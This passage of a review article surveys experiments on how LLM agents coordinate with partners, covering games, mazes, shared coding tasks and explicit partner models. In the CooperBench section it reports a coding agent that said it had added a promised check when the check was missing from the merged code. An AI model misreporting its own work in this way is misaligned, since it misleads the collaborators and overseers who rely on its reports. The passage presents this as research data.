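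*CooT* (2025) used a clearer measure in Overcooked. Its agent, a neural network trained for coordination rather than an LLM, played several games with one partner and was then suddenly paired with another who had different habits. The researchers counted how many games the agent needed to match its score with the second partner when there was no switch. It needed 3.67 games on average and six at most. The same measure would suit LLM agents, and would also detect those that notice a change but keep following an outdated plan, a failure described in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026).

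### A partner that quits in the last round

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested newer models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and decides ten times how much to pay into a common pool, with a choice of nothing, 2 units or 4 units. Unless the payments add up to at least 120, there is a known chance that everyone loses whatever they kept. An equal share of the target is 2 units per player per round.

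Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents paid almost exactly the equal share and always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at 118.

Qwen seems to follow a template triggered by the final round. When the pool was exactly one round of equal shares short, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. In games among copies of Qwen, the copies skipped the last contribution equally often whether or not the group needed it. How often Qwen skipped also varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

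Gemini's failure is different because even an excellent model of Qwen, based on its nine equal payments, would not have predicted that it would stop. Gemini could only have protected the group by paying a little extra in case someone dropped out. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to pay slightly more than the equal share, coped with the same partner. A tester could find out whether Gemini can model Qwen by having the same group play again and checking whether Gemini pays more.

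Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. The models played optimally from start to finish in only 186 of these 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share. They still adjusted to their partners. For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in payments across games with fixed partners.

Some of the waste may come from poor arithmetic. With partners that always paid 4 units, the group was certain to reach the target before the end, but Grok 4.20 paid another 16.2 units on average after the target was reached, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing more. The prompt did not show the running total, so agents had to add up the payments themselves. Showing the total would reveal whether Grok had miscounted or was paying out of habit.

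### Half a maze each

The maze experiments in *The Collaboration Gap* include some of the controls needed to identify why agents fail. The experiments tested 32 models from 2025 and earlier on six-by-six mazes. Each model worked alone with the full map, alone with two half-maps, and with a copy of itself, where each agent had one half-map. Selected models also worked with other models. Paired agents had to agree on every move and could talk for at most 50 turns.

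The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal when the agents stop. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

About half of the models were nearly perfect alone with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Almost all of them did even worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Small models trained to imitate larger ones declined the most. GPT-5 was nearly an exception, as it declined little even in larger mazes, and its few failures in the standard mazes were errors by the automatic grader.

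For many models, the single-agent tests rule out the explanations that they can't solve mazes or can't combine two half-maps. The tests don't fully rule out that the paired task is harder, because a lone agent writes out its whole route and reviews it once, while a pair has to keep track of its position through a long conversation. A fairer comparison would make a lone agent move one step at a time through a conversation of similar length.

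The evidence points mainly to communication. Working together, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In a sample conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly imitated its looser style and no longer tried to establish a shared map. In another experiment, o3 wrote only the opening message before a weaker model replaced it. That message raised the weaker models' scores substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the map and could not have worked out the route. In it, o3 had set out a coordinate system and said what information was missing. Bringing in o3 to rescue two weak models helped less the later it joined their conversation.

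Putting a coordinate system in both agents' prompts would test this explanation. If that closed the gap, the agents had lacked a shared notation rather than a model of their partner. If it didn't, the next step would be to examine how they handle a partner's mistakes. Grok 3 mini handled one well when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move. Grok recognised the confusion, went over the map again and asked for agreement, and Gemini corrected itself.

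### Coding agents with overlapping jobs

In *CooperBench*, two coding agents each add a feature to the same software. They work on separate copies and can message each other. The researchers then merge their code and run the tests for both features. The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries, and the two features usually require changes to the same code. In the comparison condition, one agent builds both features.

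| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The paper reports a fall of about 50% for its three leading models. Its abstract gives an average fall of 30%, but the counts behind this table imply 46% for all five models together.

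The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In failures caused by wrong expectations, one agent had clearly announced its work, but the other proceeded as if that work would not exist. In one broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. In one communication failure, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

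Only the first category looks like a missing or unused partner model. A broken commitment may be an ordinary coding failure, since an agent working alone can also fail to make a planned edit and report it as finished. Counting how often lone agents do this would show how much of that 32% is related to having a partner.

Messages made almost no difference to success. Across the five models, pairs succeeded 17.1% of the time with messages and 17.6% without. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits, but the agents often discussed where to edit rather than what the code should do. In one task, two agents exchanged more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One of them reported the wrong default value for a new setting, and neither noticed the error.

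The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the agents to prevent merge conflicts by giving exact files and line numbers. A prompt that asked them to agree on behaviour and default values would be a useful control.

The gap between solo and paired work persisted in a newer model, but a coordination system closed it. In *Relic* (2026), a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 of 47 tasks, and an ordinary pair completed 13. A pair using the paper's coordination system completed 28.

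### What changes when agents know the partner's task

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations more carefully in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In their conflicting tasks, two developers make requests that affect the same code. For example, one wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants an option for descending order. If each agent rewrites the sorting line for only its own request, the two versions clash, although a single line could do both. In the complementary tasks, the agents' parts must fit together through a shared interface. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

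| Condition | Conflicting tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages and know both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 77% |

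Telling the agents about each other and letting them talk made little difference. Telling each agent what the other had been asked to do recovered most of the loss, which means that much of the problem was missing information about the partner's goal. But this also allowed one agent to do the whole job, and in 15% of the conversations one agent implemented both requests while the other withdrew. A tester could separate the two effects by revealing both requests but letting each agent edit only its own part.

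Weak coding skill explains little of the gap. On conflicting tasks, 58% of the failures by pairs working in parallel involved two pieces of code that each passed their own tests but failed in every combination the researchers tried. By contrast, 92% of the lone agent's failures came from faulty implementations.

The agents' messages were usually relevant but often came too late to help. About a third went unread, and the recipient read only 21–23% before making its first edit. Timing also mattered in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), where agents could leave notes in a shared store. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials of one version. Differences between models came mainly from whether agents wrote to the store, but also from whether they checked it again after their partner had written.

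More information about the partner can do harm if the agent misreads it. When Claude agents worked in turns, showing them the history of each other's edits raised the rate at which they overwrote their partner's work from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that agents compared their partner's edits with the request they had been given and removed them as failed attempts at it. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and built on it. Agents with the history knew that someone else had made the edits, but not that their partner had a different goal. Adding the partner's request to the history would test whether they could then interpret the edits correctly.

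### Groups that keep changing their guesses

Partners are hardest to predict when everyone is adjusting at once. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and LLMs in Group Binary Search, the game Riedl also used, in which players' guesses have to add up to a hidden target. In this study, players learned after each round either the direction of the group's error or its exact size. Groups of 2 to 17 played ten games in a row, each with at most 15 rounds.

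The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution, with unsolved games counted as 15. The models reasoned in writing before each guess. Small groups had two or three players and large ones had 10 to 17.

| Players | Exact error, small groups | Exact error, large groups | Direction only, small groups | Direction only, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
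| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 14.1 |

All four models beat people in small groups when players knew only whether their total was too high or too low, so the models could search for a number well. People did better than the models when players knew the exact error, which is useful only with some idea of what the other players will do. For example, if three players learn that their total is 30 too low, they will hit the target if each adds 10 but overshoot it by 60 if each adds 30.

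The LLM groups tended to overcorrect. For an error of 10, they changed their total by about 14 on average, while people changed theirs by about 8. Overcorrecting by that much would still shrink the error from round to round, so the average overcorrection can't by itself explain why some groups never found the target.

The LLMs also differed from people in that they rarely kept the same guess. In large groups that knew the exact error, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No LLM agent ever kept the same number for a whole game. Riedl found that agents running the reasoning model Qwen3 often noticed that their group was swinging back and forth and that others might be changing their guesses, but the agents still got stuck.

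People also improved over the ten games, while the LLMs mostly did not. The LLMs may have failed to learn about their partners, since the members of each group stayed the same. But the models that reasoned in writing kept only the numbers from earlier rounds, not their reasoning, so an agent that had decided to hold still and let others adjust would have had no record of that decision. Keeping the reasoning in the prompt would be an easy control.

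Maini and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its guess when it could give a sensible reason. The model almost always changed its guess before training and almost never did by the end. Versions from partway through training often solved more games, and in fewer rounds, than the untrained or fully trained model. A model can therefore recover some of the lost performance by better calibrating when it changes its guess, without modeling a particular partner.

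Poor communication can't explain these failures, because nobody could send messages. To test whether an agent models its partners, one could replace the other players with scripted ones. The agent should correct the whole error itself if the others never change their guesses, and keep its guess unchanged if one of them always corrects the whole error. It can't see what each player did, but it can infer which group it is in from how the total moves after its own changes. An agent that reacts the same way to both groups is following a fixed rule.

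## Does giving an agent an explicit partner model help?

Many agents in these experiments lacked information about their partner or didn't use what they had. An obvious remedy is an explicit partner model, a separate program or prompt that estimates something about the partner and passes the estimate to the LLM choosing the action. Researchers have tried several designs and usually report gains. But the partner model may also add new information or give the LLM more text to reason with, and either could raise the score without the agent modeling its partner any better.

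### Two agents at a narrow passage

More reasoning about a partner can make coordination worse. Suppose two agents arrive at opposite ends of a passage with room for one. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, neither gets through.

A level-0 agent goes without thinking about its partner. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, expects it to go, and waits. A level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1, expects it to wait, and goes.

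| | Level 0 (goes) | Level 1 (waits) | Level 2 (goes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (goes) | Blocked | Both get through | Blocked |
| Level 1 (waits) | Both get through | Both wait | Both get through |
| Level 2 (goes) | Blocked | Both get through | Blocked |

Pairs succeed only when the two agents are one level apart. If the level-0 agent in a successful pair starts to reason about its partner, it becomes a level-1 agent like its partner, and the pair gets stuck.

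Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found this pattern in agents running Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. In one task, two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start from a round where both chose the same option, and each sees only its partner's last choice. A level-0 agent picks the opposite of that choice, while a level-1 agent expects its partner to switch and so keeps its own choice. Pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 in every run, and all other pairs scored 0. In a grid task where one agent had to step aside to let the other past, pairs one level apart finished in 7 or 8 moves on average, while the others almost always hit the 30-move limit without finishing.

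The levels matter less when several replies would work. When the researchers added a third option to the choosing game and made the LLM's output more random, badly matched pairs averaged between 35 and 66 points, and one well-matched pairing fell to 46.5. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Choosing a predictor by its record

Before each move, Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent runs three predictors, one for each level the partner might be at. It picks one prediction and chooses the action that fits it. After seeing what the partner did, it records an error for every predictor that was wrong.

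The researchers tried two rules for picking a predictor. "Follow the leader" uses the one with the fewest errors so far. "Hedge" multiplies a predictor's weight by 1/e, or about 0.37, for each error, then draws a predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose an agent that follows the leader keeps meeting a level-1 partner at the passage. No predictor has an error yet, so the agent tries the level-0 predictor first, expects the partner to go, and waits. The partner also waits, so the level-0 and level-2 predictors now have one error each and the level-1 predictor has none. At the next meeting, the agent expects its partner to wait and goes, having failed only once. The scores in the choosing game match this closely. The agent earned 75 with partners at levels 0 and 2 and 70 with partners at level 1, a difference of one lost round. Hedge learns more gradually, with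 its probability of using the level-1 predictor rising from 33% to 58% after the first meeting, 79% after the second and 91% after the third.

An adaptive partner has no fixed level, so pairing two adaptive agents tests them with a partner that none of the three predictors describes. Two copies of the follow-the-leader agent scored 0. They began with the same estimates and saw the same failures, so they updated their estimates identically and kept making the same choice. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 because their random draws eventually differed.

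Mu and colleagues also tried two non-LLM partners in Overcooked, a simple planning program and a trained reinforcement learning agent. The adaptive agent mostly classified both as level 0. Across mixed pairings, it needed 48 or 49 steps on average, depending on the rule, compared with 56 to 65 for agents with a fixed level. But the reinforcement learning agent also averaged 49 without estimating its partner's level.

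### Knowing when to drop a plan

A partner can also change what it is doing while the agent is partway through a plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* addresses this with BayesBeliefAgent, which plays a burrito-making version of Overcooked. An LLM, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chooses a skill such as washing plates, and ordinary code carries it out over many steps.

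A small program outside the LLM estimates the probability that the partner is performing each skill, and updates it by Bayes' rule as the partner moves. The starting probabilities depend on how often the partner performed each skill earlier in the game. The program uses the agent's own code for each skill to calculate how likely a move is under that skill, so it assumes that the partner would move much as the agent would.

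The program then interrupts the agent and has the LLM choose again if the partner's recent moves had a probability below 0.04 under the skill that seemed most likely. It does this only if the estimate had been steady, that skill had a probability of at least 65%, and the agent had not just been interrupted. Suppose the agent is on the way to fetch rice and is 80% sure that its partner is washing plates. The partner then takes two steps towards the rice, each of which would have a probability of 0.15 if it were washing plates. One such step would not be enough to interrupt the agent, but two have a combined probability of 0.15², or about 0.02, so the program interrupts it.

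The partners were 12 reinforcement learning agents, each with its own preferences among the kitchen jobs. The table shows the average team reward with GPT-4o when the researchers removed parts of the design.

| Kitchen and partners' preferences | Full agent | Interruption only | Estimate in prompt only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plates and washing | 1,533 | 1,405 | 1,190 | 1,080 |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 |
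| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,110 | 1,015 |
| Ring, plates and washing | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 |

The estimate usually helped more when it could stop the agent than when the LLM only read it in its prompt. But results varied a lot between runs, and the full agent was reliably better than the prompt-only version in just two of these six settings. In a third kitchen, where players had to hand each other ingredients, every version scored close to zero.

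The paper also measures the belief-action gap as a rate. Among decision points where the agent had correctly identified its partner's skill, this is how often it still chose or continued a skill that didn't complement the partner's, as defined by a hand-written table. With interruption, the rate fell from 41% to 20% in the open kitchen and from 38% to 28% in the ring, although the agent's estimates of its partner's skill were no more accurate. The agent also found a complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction more often (66% of the time in the open kitchen, up from 39%). The paper is inconsistent about the comparison agent in these figures, identifying it both as ProAgent, an earlier LLM planner, and as its own agent without interruption, which would be the better control.

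Frequent replanning worked about as well. In the open kitchen, an agent that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 with the first group of partners and 515 with the second. BayesBeliefAgent scored 337 with the second group. The frequent replanner was interrupted 43 times per game with the first group, compared with two for BayesBeliefAgent, so the contradiction test mainly saved computation. The frequent replanners also had the estimate in their prompts, and nobody tested frequent replanning without it.

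These partners switched between skills but kept the same preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about partners whose habits change. Averaged over four other partners, including a copy of itself, BayesBeliefAgent scored much higher than ProAgent in the ring (1,034 against 399) but only slightly higher in the open kitchen (1,067 against 1,044). TALENTS, a reinforcement learning agent that also estimates its partner's strategy, outscored the GPT-4o version in seven of the nine original settings.

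### Sorting teammates into types

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, used GPT-5 to sort Overcooked teammates into five types, such as those that concentrate on filling the pot or on plates. The agent plays a standard policy for the first 20 of 400 steps while a program records statistics about the teammate, including how long it stays near each station. The program turns these statistics into a written description and retrieves the five most similar descriptions from a collection of labelled games. It gives GPT-5 these descriptions and a summary of how each type usually behaves, and GPT-5 names a type. The agent then uses a policy trained for that type for the rest of the game.

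The table shows how often each method named the right type, followed by the average team reward.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the type from the start | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| Never adapts | 46 | 190 | 44 |
| Logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| GPT-5 with the summary of types | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
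| GPT-5 with the summary and retrieved examples | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |

The examples greatly improved GPT-5's accuracy, but each one comes with the correct label, which is extra information. A classifier that used the same statistics did about as well overall. In Asymmetric Advantage, GPT-5 with examples identified more teammates than the classifier did but earned less, evidently because some mistakes about a teammate reduce earnings more than others. It also earned slightly less than an agent that never adapted.

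GPT-5 chose no actions in these games, so the experiment tests whether an LLM can recognise a type, not whether it can coordinate. Every teammate also belonged to one of the five types. A teammate of any other type would still have received one of the five labels, and the agent could not have corrected it later.

### Warmth and competence

Rating scales can describe more kinds of partners than a short list of types can. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii et al., 2026), agents rated their partners on eight traits from 1 to 7 after each interaction and gave evidence for each rating. Four of the traits describe warmth (e.g. trustworthiness) and four describe competence (e.g. reliability). The ratings go into the agent's prompt before its next decision.

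In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B played 50 rounds of the stag hunt with a scripted partner. The partner tried for the stag with probability w (its warmth) and carried out its choice successfully with probability c (its competence). A joint catch earned the agent 5 points, and hunting a hare alone always earned it 2. The stag is therefore the better choice if

5 × w × c > 2, or w × c > 0.4.

If the partner scores 0.85 on both willingness and skill, the product is 0.72 and the agent earns 3.6 on average by hunting the stag. If the partner is willing but clumsy, scoring 0.85 and 0.15, the agent earns only about 0.6.

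A baseline agent saw the same history and also reasoned in writing before each choice. It earned 65% less than the best possible strategy, while the agent with ratings earned 15% less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratings reduced the shortfall from 135% to 78% (it can exceed 100% because many payoffs in that game are negative). The baseline could have worked out everything in the ratings from its own prompt, so the ratings must have helped Qwen to summarise or use the record. Separating warmth from competence may not have been necessary, since the stag hunt depends only on their product, which an agent could estimate by counting how often a joint hunt succeeded.

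Abdurahman and colleagues then tried the method with Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini in longer tasks, and also had each model use the other's ratings. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the enemies hidden among them, GPT-4o-mini agents scored 25.3 without ratings, 29.5 with their own and 36.5 with Qwen's. Both sets of ratings had the same format, so their content probably mattered. Qwen's ratings distinguished more sharply between players, while GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everyone favourably. Sharper ratings are not always better, though. In a research task, Qwen agents scored 76.0 with GPT-4o-mini's ratings, 70.0 with their own and 62.8 with none.

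The ratings also made agents talk more. In the research task and one of the coding tasks, agents with ratings used about twice as many tokens, and no baseline was allowed as many. Werewolf is better evidence because its rules limit how much players can say.

Ratings worked less well when the partner changed. Abdurahman and colleagues switched the scripted partner's warmth or competence halfway through the game. After the switch, agents with ratings chose the best action in the stag hunt less often than the baseline did. The prompt had told them to look for stable patterns, so they were slow to revise their view of the partner, much like a Bayesian agent that assumes its partner never changes.

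### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Most of these designs give the agent several things at once. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated them in 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Copies of the same LLM controlled a robot and a simulated human, which could not send each other messages. The researchers switched three features on and off in every combination:

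- **Observation:** an agent sees what its partner is doing when they are in the same room.
- **Sharing:** agents in the same room pool what they know about where objects are.
- **Prediction:** an agent names its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The table gives the results for DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four models. Steps measure simulated time.

| Information available | Success, no prediction | Success, with prediction | Steps, no prediction | Steps, with prediction |
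|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 5,486 |
| Sharing | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 4,249 |
| Observation | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 3,927 |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 3,551 |

Observation reduced unnecessary work for all four models. With DeepSeek, unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38% to 28% of all actions. Sharing made episodes about a quarter shorter for DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but their success rates stayed almost the same.

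For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, sharing alone lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%, but sharing and observation together raised it to 62.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model could not interpret objects that had moved with no sign of who had moved them. Labelling each piece of shared information with its source would test this.

Predicting the partner's behavior lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and information. In the other, success rose by 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Prediction also lowered success in all four settings where the two Llama models could see the whole house. The researchers suggest that an agent may leave a job undone because it expects its partner to do it. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, since the harm shrank as its predictions improved. But each reply was limited to 250 tokens, so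 the prediction may also have left less room for planning. Asking for an equally long prediction about something irrelevant would help separate the two explanations.

Predict-first prompting had helped GPT-4 with a partner that took turns, but these partners were much harder to predict. The best model under partial information correctly named the type of its partner's next action only about 35% of the time. Its score rose to about 55% when the researchers also accepted the partner's current action as a correct answer. Much of what looked like anticipation was therefore recognition of the current action, which an agent hardly needs to predict if it can see its partner.

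### What does a gain show?

The studies differ in which other explanations they rule out, and only some include partners that the partner model was not built to describe.

| What the agent estimates | Comparison that helps to explain the gain | Partners outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Level of reasoning | Level-2 agents, which make nearly as many predictions | A planning program, a trained agent and adaptive copies |
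| Current skill | Other rules for interrupting, with the same estimate in the prompt | Four other agents, but none with skills missing from the list |
| Teammate type | A simple classifier using the same statistics | None |
| Warmth and competence | The same history without ratings, and ratings by another model | No list of types, but a partner that changes halfway |
| Next action | Each kind of information switched on and off separately | No list of types, and always a copy of the same model |

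Extra computation probably doesn't explain the adaptive agent's success, because a level-2 agent has to predict a level-1 agent's behavior, which requires predicting a level-0 agent's, and it still fails with the wrong partner. The other cases are less clear because none of the studies gave agents a profile of the wrong partner in the same format and at the same length. Sarker and colleagues' random trust scores came close to such a control, and agents given random scores and advice on using them achieved part of the improvement.

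*PillagerBench* (2025) pits teams of LLM agents against each other in Minecraft. After five episodes against one opponent, a team played either the same opponent or a different one. It earned more points and won more often against the familiar opponent, despite having had the same amount of practice in both cases. In one scenario, however, its win rate did not depend on which opponent it met. Researchers could run the same comparison with cooperative partners by giving an agent the profile it had built for a different partner.

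Even when information about the partner improves performance, the gain may not carry over to unusual partners. A list of levels, skills or types is in effect a set of interaction templates with a rule for choosing among them, and its designers have decided in advance which differences between partners matter.

In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), an LLM writes its own hypotheses about the other agent's strategy instead of using a fixed list. It predicts behaviour from each hypothesis and keeps those that predict well. In the version that played the burrito game, each check moved a hypothesis's score 30% of the way towards 1 if the prediction was right, or towards −1 if it was wrong. Once a score passed 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row starting from 0, the agent stopped writing new hypotheses. Writing its own hypotheses did not help the agent in that game, where it scored 608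 with the first group of partners in the open kitchen, less than half of BayesBeliefAgent's reward. The design also depends heavily on the LLM, and in the original experiments GPT-4 did significantly better than the other models.

Newer models may have less need for an explicit partner model. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether LLMs could act on what others know rather than just describe it. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while more recent ones matched people at modelling others. Most of the gains from explicit partner models were found in those older models or in small ones such as Qwen3-8B. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in BayesBeliefAgent raised its reward in some settings and lowered it in others, but both versions had the partner model, so this does not show whether GPT-5.2 needed it less.
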